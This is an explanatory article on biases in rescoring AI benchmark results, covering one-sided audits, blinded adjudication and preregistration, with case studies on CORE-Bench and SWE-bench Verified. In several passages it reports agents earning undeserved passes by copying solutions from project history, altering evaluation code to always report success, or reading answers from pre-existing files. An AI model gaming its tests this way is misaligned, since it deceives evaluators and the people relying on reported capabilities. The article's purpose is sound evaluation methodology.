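# Correcting AI Evaluation Scores Without Bias: Blinded Adjudication and Pre-Registered Rescoring

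## How is an AI model's benchmark score produced, and how can it change afterwards?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Benchmarks contain mistakes, such as wrong entries in the answer key or tests that reject good work, and people often find them only after the scores have been published. Correcting these mistakes changes the scores, and whoever corrects them must choose which answers to check again, who should judge them and when to stop looking. These choices can push a score towards the result somebody hopes for, even if every correction is sound. Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they decide whether a patient in a drug trial really had a heart attack. They guard against bias mainly by using reviewers who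 do not know which treatment the patient received, and by setting rules before the results are in.

### From prompt to percentage

Suppose a benchmark has 200 data analysis tasks. In one of them, the model is given a file of every crossing a ferry company made in a year and has to calculate the average delay, in minutes, of the crossings that left after 6 p.m. The answer key lists 12.4.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to open the file. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Researchers call a model working inside a scaffold an agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the question, a list of the available tools and instructions for submitting an answer. The model writes some code, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. The model then corrects a mistake, runs the code again and submits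 "12.40". The transcript is the full record of what the model did and wrote.

A benchmark's instructions can be strict. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model must submit its answer as a small computer program that finishes within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing.

The grader then decides whether the answer is correct. It can be a test suite, an answer key, a person or another language model. In the ferry task, it is a line of code that compares the submitted text with the key character by character. It marks "12.40" wrong because the key has "12.4". *Grading the Grader* (2026) reports that the default grader of DSGym, a real data-analysis benchmark, also treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers.

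Another task in the same set asks for a one-page memo on the causes of the delays. Many different memos could be right, so the benchmark's makers write a rubric instead of an answer key. A rubric is a set of criteria for scoring an open-ended answer. This one might give a point for naming the two worst routes and another for supporting each with a figure from the file. People can apply a rubric, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often give the memo and the rubric to a second language model, called a language-model judge.

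Such judges are not fully consistent. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that up to one verdict in six flipped when the same judge graded twice under identical conditions, though these flips explained almost none of the variation in overall scores. Switching to a judge model from a different company had a larger effect, raising the agents' scores by about 11.5 points without changing their ranking. Evaluators should check a judge's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from nine countries and the European Union.

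The last step is to add up the passing answers. If 120 of the 200 answers pass, the model scores 60%, and changing one verdict moves the score by half a percentage point.

### How a score can change once the answers are in

Any of these stages can turn out to be faulty, and repairing it can move the score after the model has finished. The usual changes are these:

- A corrected answer key: the ferry key should have been 12.9, so models that answered 12.9 gain a point and models that answered 12.4 lose one.
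- A loosened grader: on the benchmark CORE-Bench, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recounts, the grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and a looser one would accept the rounding.
- A tightened grader: a coding task gets a second test with fresh data, and programs that merely print the expected number stop passing.
- A changed rubric or set of criteria: version 1.0.0 of τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks, according to Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*.
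- A removed task: the June 2026 update of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* and its harder companion tier corrected 135 problems and dropped 12 altogether.
- A manual regrade: people reread attempts by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at the physics research tasks of *FrontierPhysics* (2026), and found that nine of 168 had wrongly failed.
- A rerun: the model attempts a task again, and its new answer replaces the old one.

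Removing a task alters the percentage even if no verdict changes. If the ferry benchmark drops one task that the model failed, the model's score becomes 120 passes out of 199, or 60.3%.

A rerun collects new answers from the model, while every other change on the list is a form of rescoring, which computes a new score from answers already collected. Epoch AI had to do both in January 2026, when it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. For one problem, the grader was at fault, so Epoch AI regraded the saved solutions and credited five model versions with solving it. For the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the saved solutions answered the wrong question and regrading them would not have helped. Epoch AI therefore gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and two solved it. Models below that threshold got no second attempt. The private set has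 48 problems, so each one is worth about two percentage points.

If the same answers are marked again, any change in the score must come from the marking. If the model is run again, the score can also change because the model's output varies between attempts or because something else in the set-up has changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the set-up can affect scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with a scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. These scores come from different set-ups, so neither is a correction of the other.

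Reports do not always separate corrections to a benchmark from changes to the scaffold. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%, after Anthropic fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and switched to a less constrained scaffold. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 17% underestimate to overly strict grading, so most of the rise must have come from the other fixes and the new scaffold.

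Rescoring alone can change a score substantially. Liu found an example in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking that included results for nine models on an airline customer-service benchmark. The models were run under two scaffolds, a general-purpose one and one written for the benchmark. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general-purpose scaffold often closed its conversations in some other way, so the grader scored only 51% of them and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded conversations without rerunning any model. On the 41 tasks he compared, the general-purpose scaffold's pooled accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap between the scaffolds disappeared.

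Regrading software can also introduce errors. When Liu regraded old τ²-bench files from a telecoms task set, the official command misread how four of them had been recorded, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command still printed a result each time, and a reader could not have detected the error from the score alone.

### False rejects and false accepts

A false reject is a correct answer that the grader marked wrong, like the "12.40" in the ferry task. A false accept is an answer marked correct that does not meet the task's real requirement. Kirgis and colleagues collected several ways agents get false accepts, such as copying the solution from a project's later history or altering the evaluation code so that it always reports success.

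False rejects and false accepts move a score in opposite directions. In the 200-task benchmark, each false reject lowers the model's score by half a percentage point, and each false accept raises it by the same amount. With ten of each, the score would still be the correct 60% despite twenty wrong verdicts, and correcting only one kind of error would make the score less accurate.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked "fail" verdicts from five benchmarks, in which agents operate websites and other software, against the recorded evidence. It judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, with a margin of error from about 10% to 22%. Roughly two thirds of the wrong verdicts were false rejects, and the rest came from broken tasks. The rate depended heavily on the type of grader. WebArena, which matches the text of answers, had 21.7% false rejects in the sample, while WorkArena,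 which inspects the state of the software afterwards, had no wrong verdicts among 24. The study checked only failures, so these figures don't measure how many passes were undeserved.

Grading errors don't affect all models equally. Some tasks from METR, an independent evaluation group, asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic points out that this penalised models that followed the instruction and favoured models that ignored it. Correcting such an error can therefore change how the models rank.

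Other cases are harder to judge. On a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the task as written. Anthropic considers this solution better for the customer than the expected one. That may well be right, but Anthropic also built the model, and someone else could reasonably hold that an agent should not look for loopholes in its employer's rules. Someone has to rule on such cases, and the ruling can depend on who they are and what they know at the time.

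### Blinding, adjudication and preregistration

Blinding means hiding facts that could sway a reviewer's ruling, such as which model gave the answer and how the grader first marked it. In clinical trials, the people who assess outcomes may likewise not be told which treatment a patient had. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, warns that knowing the treatment biases subjective outcomes in particular.

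In adjudication, reviewers follow written rules to make a final ruling on disputed or sampled cases. *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention* describes a trial in which three independent cardiologists, blinded to treatment, check each reported event against criteria set beforehand.

Preregistration is a time-stamped record of a study's methods and decision rules, made before the results are known. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a check on five AI benchmarks, was preregistered, but two kinds of failure were discovered only after the plan was filed. The paper therefore labels the analyses that followed as exploratory.

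### What people build on a score

A capability claim is a statement, based on a benchmark result, about what a model can do. The simplest kind is a score, such as Astra's 99.9%. Another is a ranking, which can change even when the grading fix is one that everyone accepts. When Liu applied an announced grading update to τ²-bench's banking tasks, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A claim can also be that a model has crossed a threshold, as when ARC Prize reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of game levels. Finally, people declare a benchmark solved, which usually means they stop using it to compare the best models.

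OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that benchmark results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, says that readers of evaluation reports include business decision-makers and procurement specialists. *Fortune* reporter Forlini (2026) observes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that topping a leaderboard can also help a company win customers and hire engineers.

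Forlini wrote about the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI changed several published scores within hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate, the share of answers with made-up content, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath Tier 4 score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Other changes raised Anthropic's results on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of each model's performance. Nothing in the episode proves bad faith, but whoever made the changes knew which company each number belonged to.

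Somebody has to correct a known scoring error, because otherwise the score's makers would be publishing a number they know is wrong. The person who corrects it usually has the transcript open with the model's name on it, can see the first verdict, knows how the model ranks against its rivals, and often works for the company that built it. An Anthropic researcher found the faults in CORE-Bench after Anthropic's own model had scored 42%. The faults were real, but we can't tell from the corrected score whether anyone would have searched as hard if the first score had been 95%.

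## How can fixing real grading errors make a score less accurate?

When a score is disappointing, people read the transcripts of the tasks that the model failed, find some right answers that the grader rejected, and change those verdicts to passes. They give the original passes less attention because nothing about them looks wrong. Checking only failures, or only passes, for grading errors is a one-sided audit. It can leave the score less accurate than the faulty grader did, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

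### A worked example

Suppose a model truly solves 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. The grader rejects one in ten of the right answers and accepts one in five of the wrong ones:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The automatic score is 69, only one point too low, because the seven false rejects and six false accepts nearly cancel out. A reviewer then rereads all 31 failures and judges each one correctly. Seven become passes, which raises the score to 76. The error has grown from one point to six, because the six false accepts are still counted as passes and no false rejects remain to offset them. If the reviewer had also reread the 69 passes, six would have become failures and the score would have been 70.

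To put this generally, let p be the share of tasks the model truly solves, a the share of its right answers that the grader rejects, and b the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. The automatic score is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The first term counts the right answers that pass and the second counts the wrong ones that pass. A perfect audit of the failures brings a down to zero and leaves b alone, so the score becomes

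p + (1 − p)b

This score can be too high but never too low. A perfect audit of the passes alone has the opposite effect, giving p(1 − a), which is 63 in the example. Anyone who wanted the model to look weak could choose that audit.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same formula to language-model judges and point out that raw scores are too high when true accuracy is low and too low when it is high. The two errors cancel exactly when p equals b/(a + b), which is about 67% with the error rates above. The model in the example solves 70%, so its automatic score is nearly right by luck. An evaluator who knew a and b could solve the equation for p, but estimating a and b requires people to check a sample of verdicts.

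The damage is worse when people compare models. Suppose a rival model also solves 70 tasks, has the same error rates, and also scores 69. If nobody rereads the rival's failures, it appears to be seven points behind a model that is no better. Rereading both models' failures would put both at 76, which is too high but correctly ties them. If a and b are the same for every model, auditing only the failures of all the models makes the gaps between their scores more accurate. A true gap of ten points appears as seven in the automatic scores and eight after the audit. But b can differ a lot between models, and the audit doesn't correct for those differences.

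Reviewers often fix the answer key or the test itself, so the correction applies to every model. This still favors the model whose failures the reviewer read. Suppose two equally able models both score 69 because the grader wrongly rejected seven answers from each, and only three of the affected tasks are the same for both. An audit of the first model's failures fixes all seven tasks that hurt it but only three of those that hurt the other, so their scores rise to 76 and 72.

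*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark for data-engineering agents, has this weakness and acknowledges it. The correction started from tasks that one agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, had failed. Other agents may fail on other tasks and expose undiscovered errors. The team tried the corrected benchmark on a second agent but judged auditing the failures of many agents too expensive, since a full run takes several days and costs hundreds of dollars.

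### When checking only the failures does no harm

Before the audit, the score is wrong by the difference between the false rejects, pa, and the false accepts, (1 − p)b. Afterwards it is wrong by the false accepts alone. The audit therefore increases the error whenever there are some false rejects but fewer than twice as many as there are false accepts, or 0 < pa < 2(1 − p)b.

The example has six false accepts, so the audit makes the score less accurate if there are between one and eleven false rejects. With twelve, the score goes from six points too low to six points too high. With fourteen, the audit would raise the automatic score from 62 to 76, cutting the error from eight points to six.

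An evaluator needs figures for both kinds of error to know which side of the line a real benchmark is on. In the example, 7 of the 31 failures (23%) are false rejects, close to the 21.7% that *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found on WebArena. But an audit that checks only the failures gives no estimate of b.

The formula also shows that a failures-only audit is safe in two cases. The first is when the grader almost never accepts a wrong answer, for instance because the answer is a long number that nobody could guess. The second is when the model solves nearly everything, which leaves few wrong answers for the grader to accept. Say a model solves 97 of 100 tasks, and the grader rejects ten of those answers and accepts one of the three wrong ones. The automatic score is 88, nine points below the true score. Rereading the twelve failures raises it to 98, one point above. This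 is the best argument for checking only the last few failures on a benchmark that looks nearly solved. Most of those failures may well be grading errors, and reading 12 transcripts takes much less time than reading 100.

The defence depends on the passes being real, but agents sometimes pass by copying a solution or taking some other shortcut. If a second model solves only 70 tasks, and the grader rejects seven of its right answers but accepts 25 of its 30 wrong ones because of a shortcut, its automatic score is also 88. A reviewer who opens its twelve failures finds seven grading errors, concludes that the grader is too strict, and raises the score to 95, when it should be 70. This model's failures look much like those of the model that solved 97, so a reviewer could tell the two apart only by opening the passes.

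Undeserved passes occur on real benchmarks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites UTBoost, a project that added tests to SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. The added tests exposed incorrect fixes that the benchmark had accepted. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether an automated auditor that reads transcripts was merely flagging the tasks that agents had failed. On most of the benchmarks compared, the agent had passed a noticeable share of the tasks with the most serious flags. A flag does not prove that a pass was undeserved, but it is a reason to check the pass, which a reviewer who reads only failures would not do.

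### Medical testing had the same problem

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call a version of this mistake discrepant resolution. They compare a new test for a disease with an established but imperfect one. When the two disagree, they run a third, better test and correct the record, but they assume that matching results are right. Rechecking only the failures on an AI benchmark is much the same, because a model fails a question when its answer disagrees with the answer key and passes when it agrees.

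The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which a new test and an old one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. After a perfect third test settles the nine disagreements, the apparent agreement rises to 219, or 99.5%. But the example also gives everyone's true condition, and the new test was right for only 212 people, or 96.4%. The third test caught one of its eight errors. In the other seven cases, both tests had given the same wrong result, so nobody retested those people. As an estimate of the new test's accuracy, the original figure was off by one person and the corrected figure was off by seven.

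The FDA adds that the apparent agreement would improve even if the third test were a coin flip, because results can move from disagreement to agreement but never back. Likewise, a reviewer who tossed a coin for each of the 31 failures in the worked example would add about 15 points to the score. A large rise after an audit of failures is therefore poor evidence that the reviewing was careful.

According to the FDA, no known method can validly estimate a test's accuracy by settling only the disagreements between two tests, even with a perfect third test. Researchers must also check at least some of the cases in which the two tests agree. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) examined an even narrower practice, in which laboratories retested only people who tested positive on the new test but negative on the old one. Every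 retest that confirmed an infection then counted in the new test's favour.

Researchers have since taken the warning seriously. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of a new test for respiratory infections, researchers ran a third test on 86 disagreements between the new test and a comparison test. The third test agreed with the new test 55 times and with the comparison test 31 times. The researchers published those counts but did not use them to change any result.

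A benchmark team can protect itself in the same way, by checking passes as well as failures and treating every model alike. It can also look for faults in the tasks themselves, whether or not a model failed them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used language models to audit the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench for such faults. In one version, the auditors saw only the task definitions, so the agents' failures could not influence them. The benchmark's makers have confirmed 12 defects, including tasks that nobody could solve and grading code that rejected correct solutions.

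### Do people really check bad news harder?

People can audit failures without any wishful thinking, since failures are the obvious place to look for false rejects. But psychologists have found that people scrutinize a conclusion more closely when they dislike it.

*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) reports an experiment with 44 Cornell University students. A questionnaire first classed each student as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. The students then had to test the claim that everyone of one emotional type in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. Each of four cards stood for one man, with his emotional type on one side and "early death" or "late death" on the other. The students could see one side of each card and had to pick two to turn over. The right cards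 are the one showing the emotional type named in the claim and the one showing "late death", because only those two could prove the claim false. People usually overlook the "late death" card.

When the claim linked a student's own type to an early death, 11 of 24 students picked the right cards, compared with 2 of 20 when it was about the other type. Dawson and her co-authors attribute the difference to people asking "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of one they don't. The sample was small, and the threat of an early death is much more personal than a low benchmark score. The threatened students reasoned better than the others. Scrutiny of bad news is useful, and the bias arises because good news doesn't get the same scrutiny.

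Psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez found a similar pattern in how long people keep looking. Decision Science News, in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, quotes Dan Gilbert's summary of their work. Ditto and Lopez told people a strip of paper would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some heard the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others heard it would turn green if they didn't. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom green meant good health waited much longer before accepting the result.

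A more recent experiment is closer to checking a grader. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, studied 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. As part of a coding test, the applicants analysed data from an imaginary trial of a teaching programme, just after reading about six real trials of similar programmes, all with positive results. In the data, a test score of 99 meant that the score was missing. Applicants who forgot to remove the 99s would get either a strong positive effect, as expected, or a strong negative one, depending on which version of the data they had received. The true effect was about zero in both versions.

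Among applicants who could run the required analysis, only 7.8% caught the mistake at the first opportunity when it produced the expected result. Ferman and Finamor estimate that an unexpected result raised detection by 1.4 percentage points, or nearly a fifth, but the evidence is weak. Their preregistered estimate was 1.0 point, with a p-value of 0.61, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The 1.4-point estimate has a p-value of about 0.05, but it also draws on a second comparison that they thought of after running the experiment. The applicants had no reason to care whether the teaching programme worked, so the experiment tested only the effect of surprise. Ferman and Finamor conjecture that favourable results may escape scrutiny in the same way.

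Together, these experiments make it plausible that a benchmark team would search harder for errors after a low score than after a high one, as may have happened with CORE-Bench. The experiments involved students and job applicants, so they don't measure how large the effect is among professional auditors of AI models.

### Ambiguous answers

Bias can enter through the rulings as well as the choice of answers to recheck, because some answers have no clearly correct ruling. Suppose that ten of the failures on a 100-task benchmark are ambiguous because the instructions allow two readings and the model followed the one that the benchmark's makers hadn't thought of. A reviewer who knows that the answers come from her own company's model accepts eight of them, while a reviewer who doesn't know whose they are accepts five. The first reviewer's score is three points higher, though neither reviewer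 has made a plainly wrong ruling.

The blinded reviewer may be too strict or too lenient, so her count of five may be wrong, but she can't be more lenient towards one company than another. If the informed reviewer would have accepted only five of the same answers from a competitor, her own company's model has gained a three-point lead just because she knew whose answers they were.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* involved such choices. It corrected the grader where the grader had rejected a legitimate way of presenting the data, but left a task unchanged if its description seemed truly unclear. The paper acknowledges that reasonable people might draw this line differently. One data engineer sorted all 660 data columns under review. On a random sample of 50, annotators agreed closely about whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, with a score of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This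 shows that others can apply the categories consistently, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias, because people who know the same facts and hope for the same result can lean the same way.

Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, warn that almost every recorded event has something unusual about it. A physicist who examines events one at a time can therefore find a reason to keep or discard nearly any of them. A reviewer reading a long transcript can similarly find a reason to keep or change its grade.

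The main safeguard is blinding, together with written rules for unclear cases. Physicists usually blind themselves by hiding the final result until they have settled the analysis, but Klein and Roodman doubt that any such method works when a person must inspect every event. Reviewers of AI answers must read them one at a time, so blinding has to hide other things, such as the model's name.

Blinding would not have prevented the error in the worked example. A reviewer who did not know which model she was judging, but received only its 31 failures, would still have changed seven of them to passes and produced a score of 76.

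### Knowing when to stop

Deciding when to stop checking can also bias a score, even if the reviewer chooses cases fairly and judges each one correctly. The model in the earlier example starts at 69 points, with seven false rejects and six false accepts. This time the reviewer goes through the 100 transcripts in random order, with passes and failures mixed together. The score rises one point for each false reject she corrects and falls one point for each false accept, so it always finishes at 70 if she reads to the end. But if a rival has 71 points and she stops as soon as the model overtakes it, she will report a score of 72 in about 42% of the possible orders.

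Klein and Roodman say stopping bias is probably the most common kind of bias in nuclear and particle physics. Their best-known example is a set of four measurements of the speed of light made between 1930 and 1940, which agreed well with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second away from the value that later experiments established. A later review of those experiments suggested that an investigator keeps looking for errors until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops.

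Klein and Roodman also examined the history of four other quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. New measurements tended to fall closer to the average published at the time than to the value accepted later. They regard this as circumstantial evidence, because measurements made with the same technique could have shared an undiscovered fault.

Roodman (2003) argues in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that a result's agreement with earlier ones is almost no evidence that the measurement was done correctly, so it is no reason to stop looking for mistakes. By the same reasoning, a benchmark team should not be reassured when a corrected score matches their expectations, even though the agreement feels like confirmation and makes it tempting to stop checking.

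The remedy is to set the stopping point before anyone knows the result. For a benchmark, reviewers could commit to reading every transcript, or a set number chosen at random, and to publishing the score whatever it is. In an essay quoted by The Stanford Daily, Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter, who promote blind analysis outside physics, similarly write that researchers should agree, before they see the real result, to publish it "without further rounds of debugging or rethinking". Perlmutter told PsyPost, for *blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*, that blinding makes people look for errors whether or not the result is surprising.

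A team can also complete an audit properly but not publish the results. A developer might audit its model's results on five benchmarks, find that three scores go up and two go down, and publish only the three increases. Even if each published correction were accurate, the model would look better than it is. If the developer had preregistered all five audits, readers would know that two were missing.

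## What happened when widely used AI benchmarks were corrected?

Since late 2025, benchmark makers, AI companies and outside researchers have rechecked several of the best-known AI benchmarks. Some reviewed only a model's failures, some only its passes, and a few reviewed a random sample of cases. The makers of CORE-Bench have corrected it twice. In December 2025 they regraded one model's failures, and in June 2026 they reported on a review of both passes and failures.

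### Regrading one model's failures

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The agent gets a scientific paper's code and data and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The hardest level has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Princeton researchers and their collaborators run it as part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which used one standard scaffold per benchmark to compare models on equal terms.

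Opus 4.5 scored 42% with that standard scaffold, called CORE-Agent. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and that some of its remaining failures were grading errors. The team spent three days checking his results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the model scored 78% with Claude Code under the original grading, and 95% after the team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one. The change of scaffold therefore accounts for 36 of the 53 points gained, and the corrections for 17.

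The team traced the eight wrong verdicts to two faults. When it built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of the next run. With three runs, that range extends about five standard deviations either side of the average, which is wide if the results vary. But if all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the range shrinks to a single point, so the grader rejects an answer that differs only in its last decimal places. The other fault was loose task wording, because the grader did not accept every sensible reading. The team read Opus 4.5's answers to the eight tasks and passed them all. It removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works.

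Many of these errors show up only with capable agents. When CORE-Bench came out, the best agents scored about 20%, and they usually failed long before the exact form of the answer mattered. Opus 4.5 reached final answers, often by a correct method that the team had not expected. The team concluded that automatic grading works on this benchmark up to scores of about 80%, and that people should check the remaining tasks by hand because grading bugs are often why those tasks remain unsolved.

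The reported numbers are slightly inconsistent. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the automatic score as 77.78%, which is 35 of 45 tasks and leaves ten failures. Regrading eight of those as correct and removing one should leave a single failure, for a score of 43 out of 44, or 97.7%. But the team reports two remaining failures, and the leaderboard's corrected score of 95.5% matches 42 out of 44. Neither page explains the difference. It is only one task, so it hardly affects the conclusion, but readers could have resolved it if the team had published a list of the changes.

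The larger problem is that the team describes rereading only the failures of one run by one model, without blinding, and mentions no check of the 35 passes. Only the top entry of the leaderboard's 49 shows a manually corrected score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also running in Claude Code, is second with 62.2%. The two models are seven tasks apart on automatic grading, or about 16 points, but the gap between the corrected 95.5% and Sonnet's uncorrected score is 33 points. Sonnet may have given right answers to some of the same eight tasks, in which case the true gap is smaller.

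The people who did the regrading did not work for Anthropic, which makes the correction more credible. But an Anthropic researcher had pointed them to the model and to the errors.

### Going back for the passes

Six months later, the same group returned to the benchmark in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They searched transcripts from their best agents with Docent, a tool in which language models flag passages that match a written rubric. The rubric covered failures where the agent had in fact solved the task, and passes where it had skipped the reproduction or computed the wrong thing. It also covered any task where the agent could read the answer in a file that was there from the start. People then read all the failures and everything Docent had flagged, so no one was due to check an undeserved pass that Docent missed.

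They found errors in 15 tasks. Seven had grading faults, four were unsolvable and three had badly worded questions. In the last one, the question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key listed the lowest. Twenty tasks offered a shortcut, including four of the 15 with errors. Altogether, 31 of the 45 tasks had problems, compared with the nine the team had corrected in December.

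Some of the shortcuts were very simple. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. Another asked how many arguments researchers had made to defend the methods of their disputed study, which an agent could answer by counting rows in a spreadsheet, without reproducing anything. Neither fault would make a correct answer fail, so checking failed answers would be unlikely to reveal it.

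Rereading failures also turned up faults. One task was to identify which line in a plot was highest at a certain point. The benchmark's makers had run the code three times and got the same answer each time, so they thought the answer never changed. After several agents failed the task without making any visible mistake, the makers ran the code twice more and found that the answer changed from run to run.

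The team also wrote down a rule for each situation. If the agent had reproduced the work correctly and still failed, they would edit the task or its grading. If it had passed by guessing or by copying from an existing file, they would remove the task. If it had run only the part of the code it needed and got the right answer, they would let the pass stand. Others might have set that last rule differently, but it did not depend on which model had given the answer.

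The team removed 16 of the 45 original tasks, edited another 15, and added ten new ones to make a 39-task version called CORE-Bench v1.1. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7% on it (35 out of 39). This doesn't mean the earlier score of 95% was five points too high, because the two task sets differ, the model attempted the new set from scratch, and with only 39 tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 96%. We also can't determine from the new score how many of the original passes came through shortcuts.

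Nadgir and colleagues do not mention blinding the people who read the transcripts, but they gave all 20 combinations of model and scaffold the same tasks and grader, so the v1.1 scores are comparable with one another. One agent scored 100% and several reached 97.4%, so the claim that the best agents had nearly solved this kind of task still held on a much fairer test.

### SWE-bench Verified, from both ends

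In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. Software engineers had first screened 1,699 of the original tasks to remove unfair ones, with three engineers reviewing each task. The grader runs two sets of tests on the model's code, and the model sees neither set. One set fails until the bug is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

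By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had nearly stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

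In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task asked for a tool to read Python type hints, and its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered features beyond those in the task description. One of these descriptions came from a code change that had fixed three separate problems. It mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

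The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It probably overstates the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests make models fail. The audit does show that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% at which progress had slowed. That supports OpenAI's suspicion that faulty tasks were holding scores down.

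A sample chosen this way can't show how often the tests accept bad code. If a task's tests are too lenient, a model like o3 will tend to pass it every time, which keeps the task out of the sample. The auditors didn't review the other 362 tasks.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark with questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its makers started from questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on, which they call "a biased slice", and they say the overall error rate is still unmeasured. In about 95 cases, a capable system disagreed with the key, but the makers left the key unchanged because they could not prove it wrong. This rule makes the key less accurate if the system was right, but it stops the key from drifting towards a strong model's answers.

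OpenAI also found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter of that name, so the model had evidently been trained on the release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions.

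This makes the benchmark hard to repair by rescoring. If OpenAI loosened the unfair tests, the 31 passes would still count, although the model had probably relied on memory for at least some of them. If it deleted the faulty tasks, it would be using a list based on its own model's failures, which could favour OpenAI's models over competitors that had failed on other tasks. OpenAI instead stopped reporting the benchmark, without rescoring any model, and advised other developers to stop reporting it too.

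In March 2026, METR studied code that had passed SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects and asked them to review 296 fixes written by five AI models, as if deciding whether to accept them into the project. The fixes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

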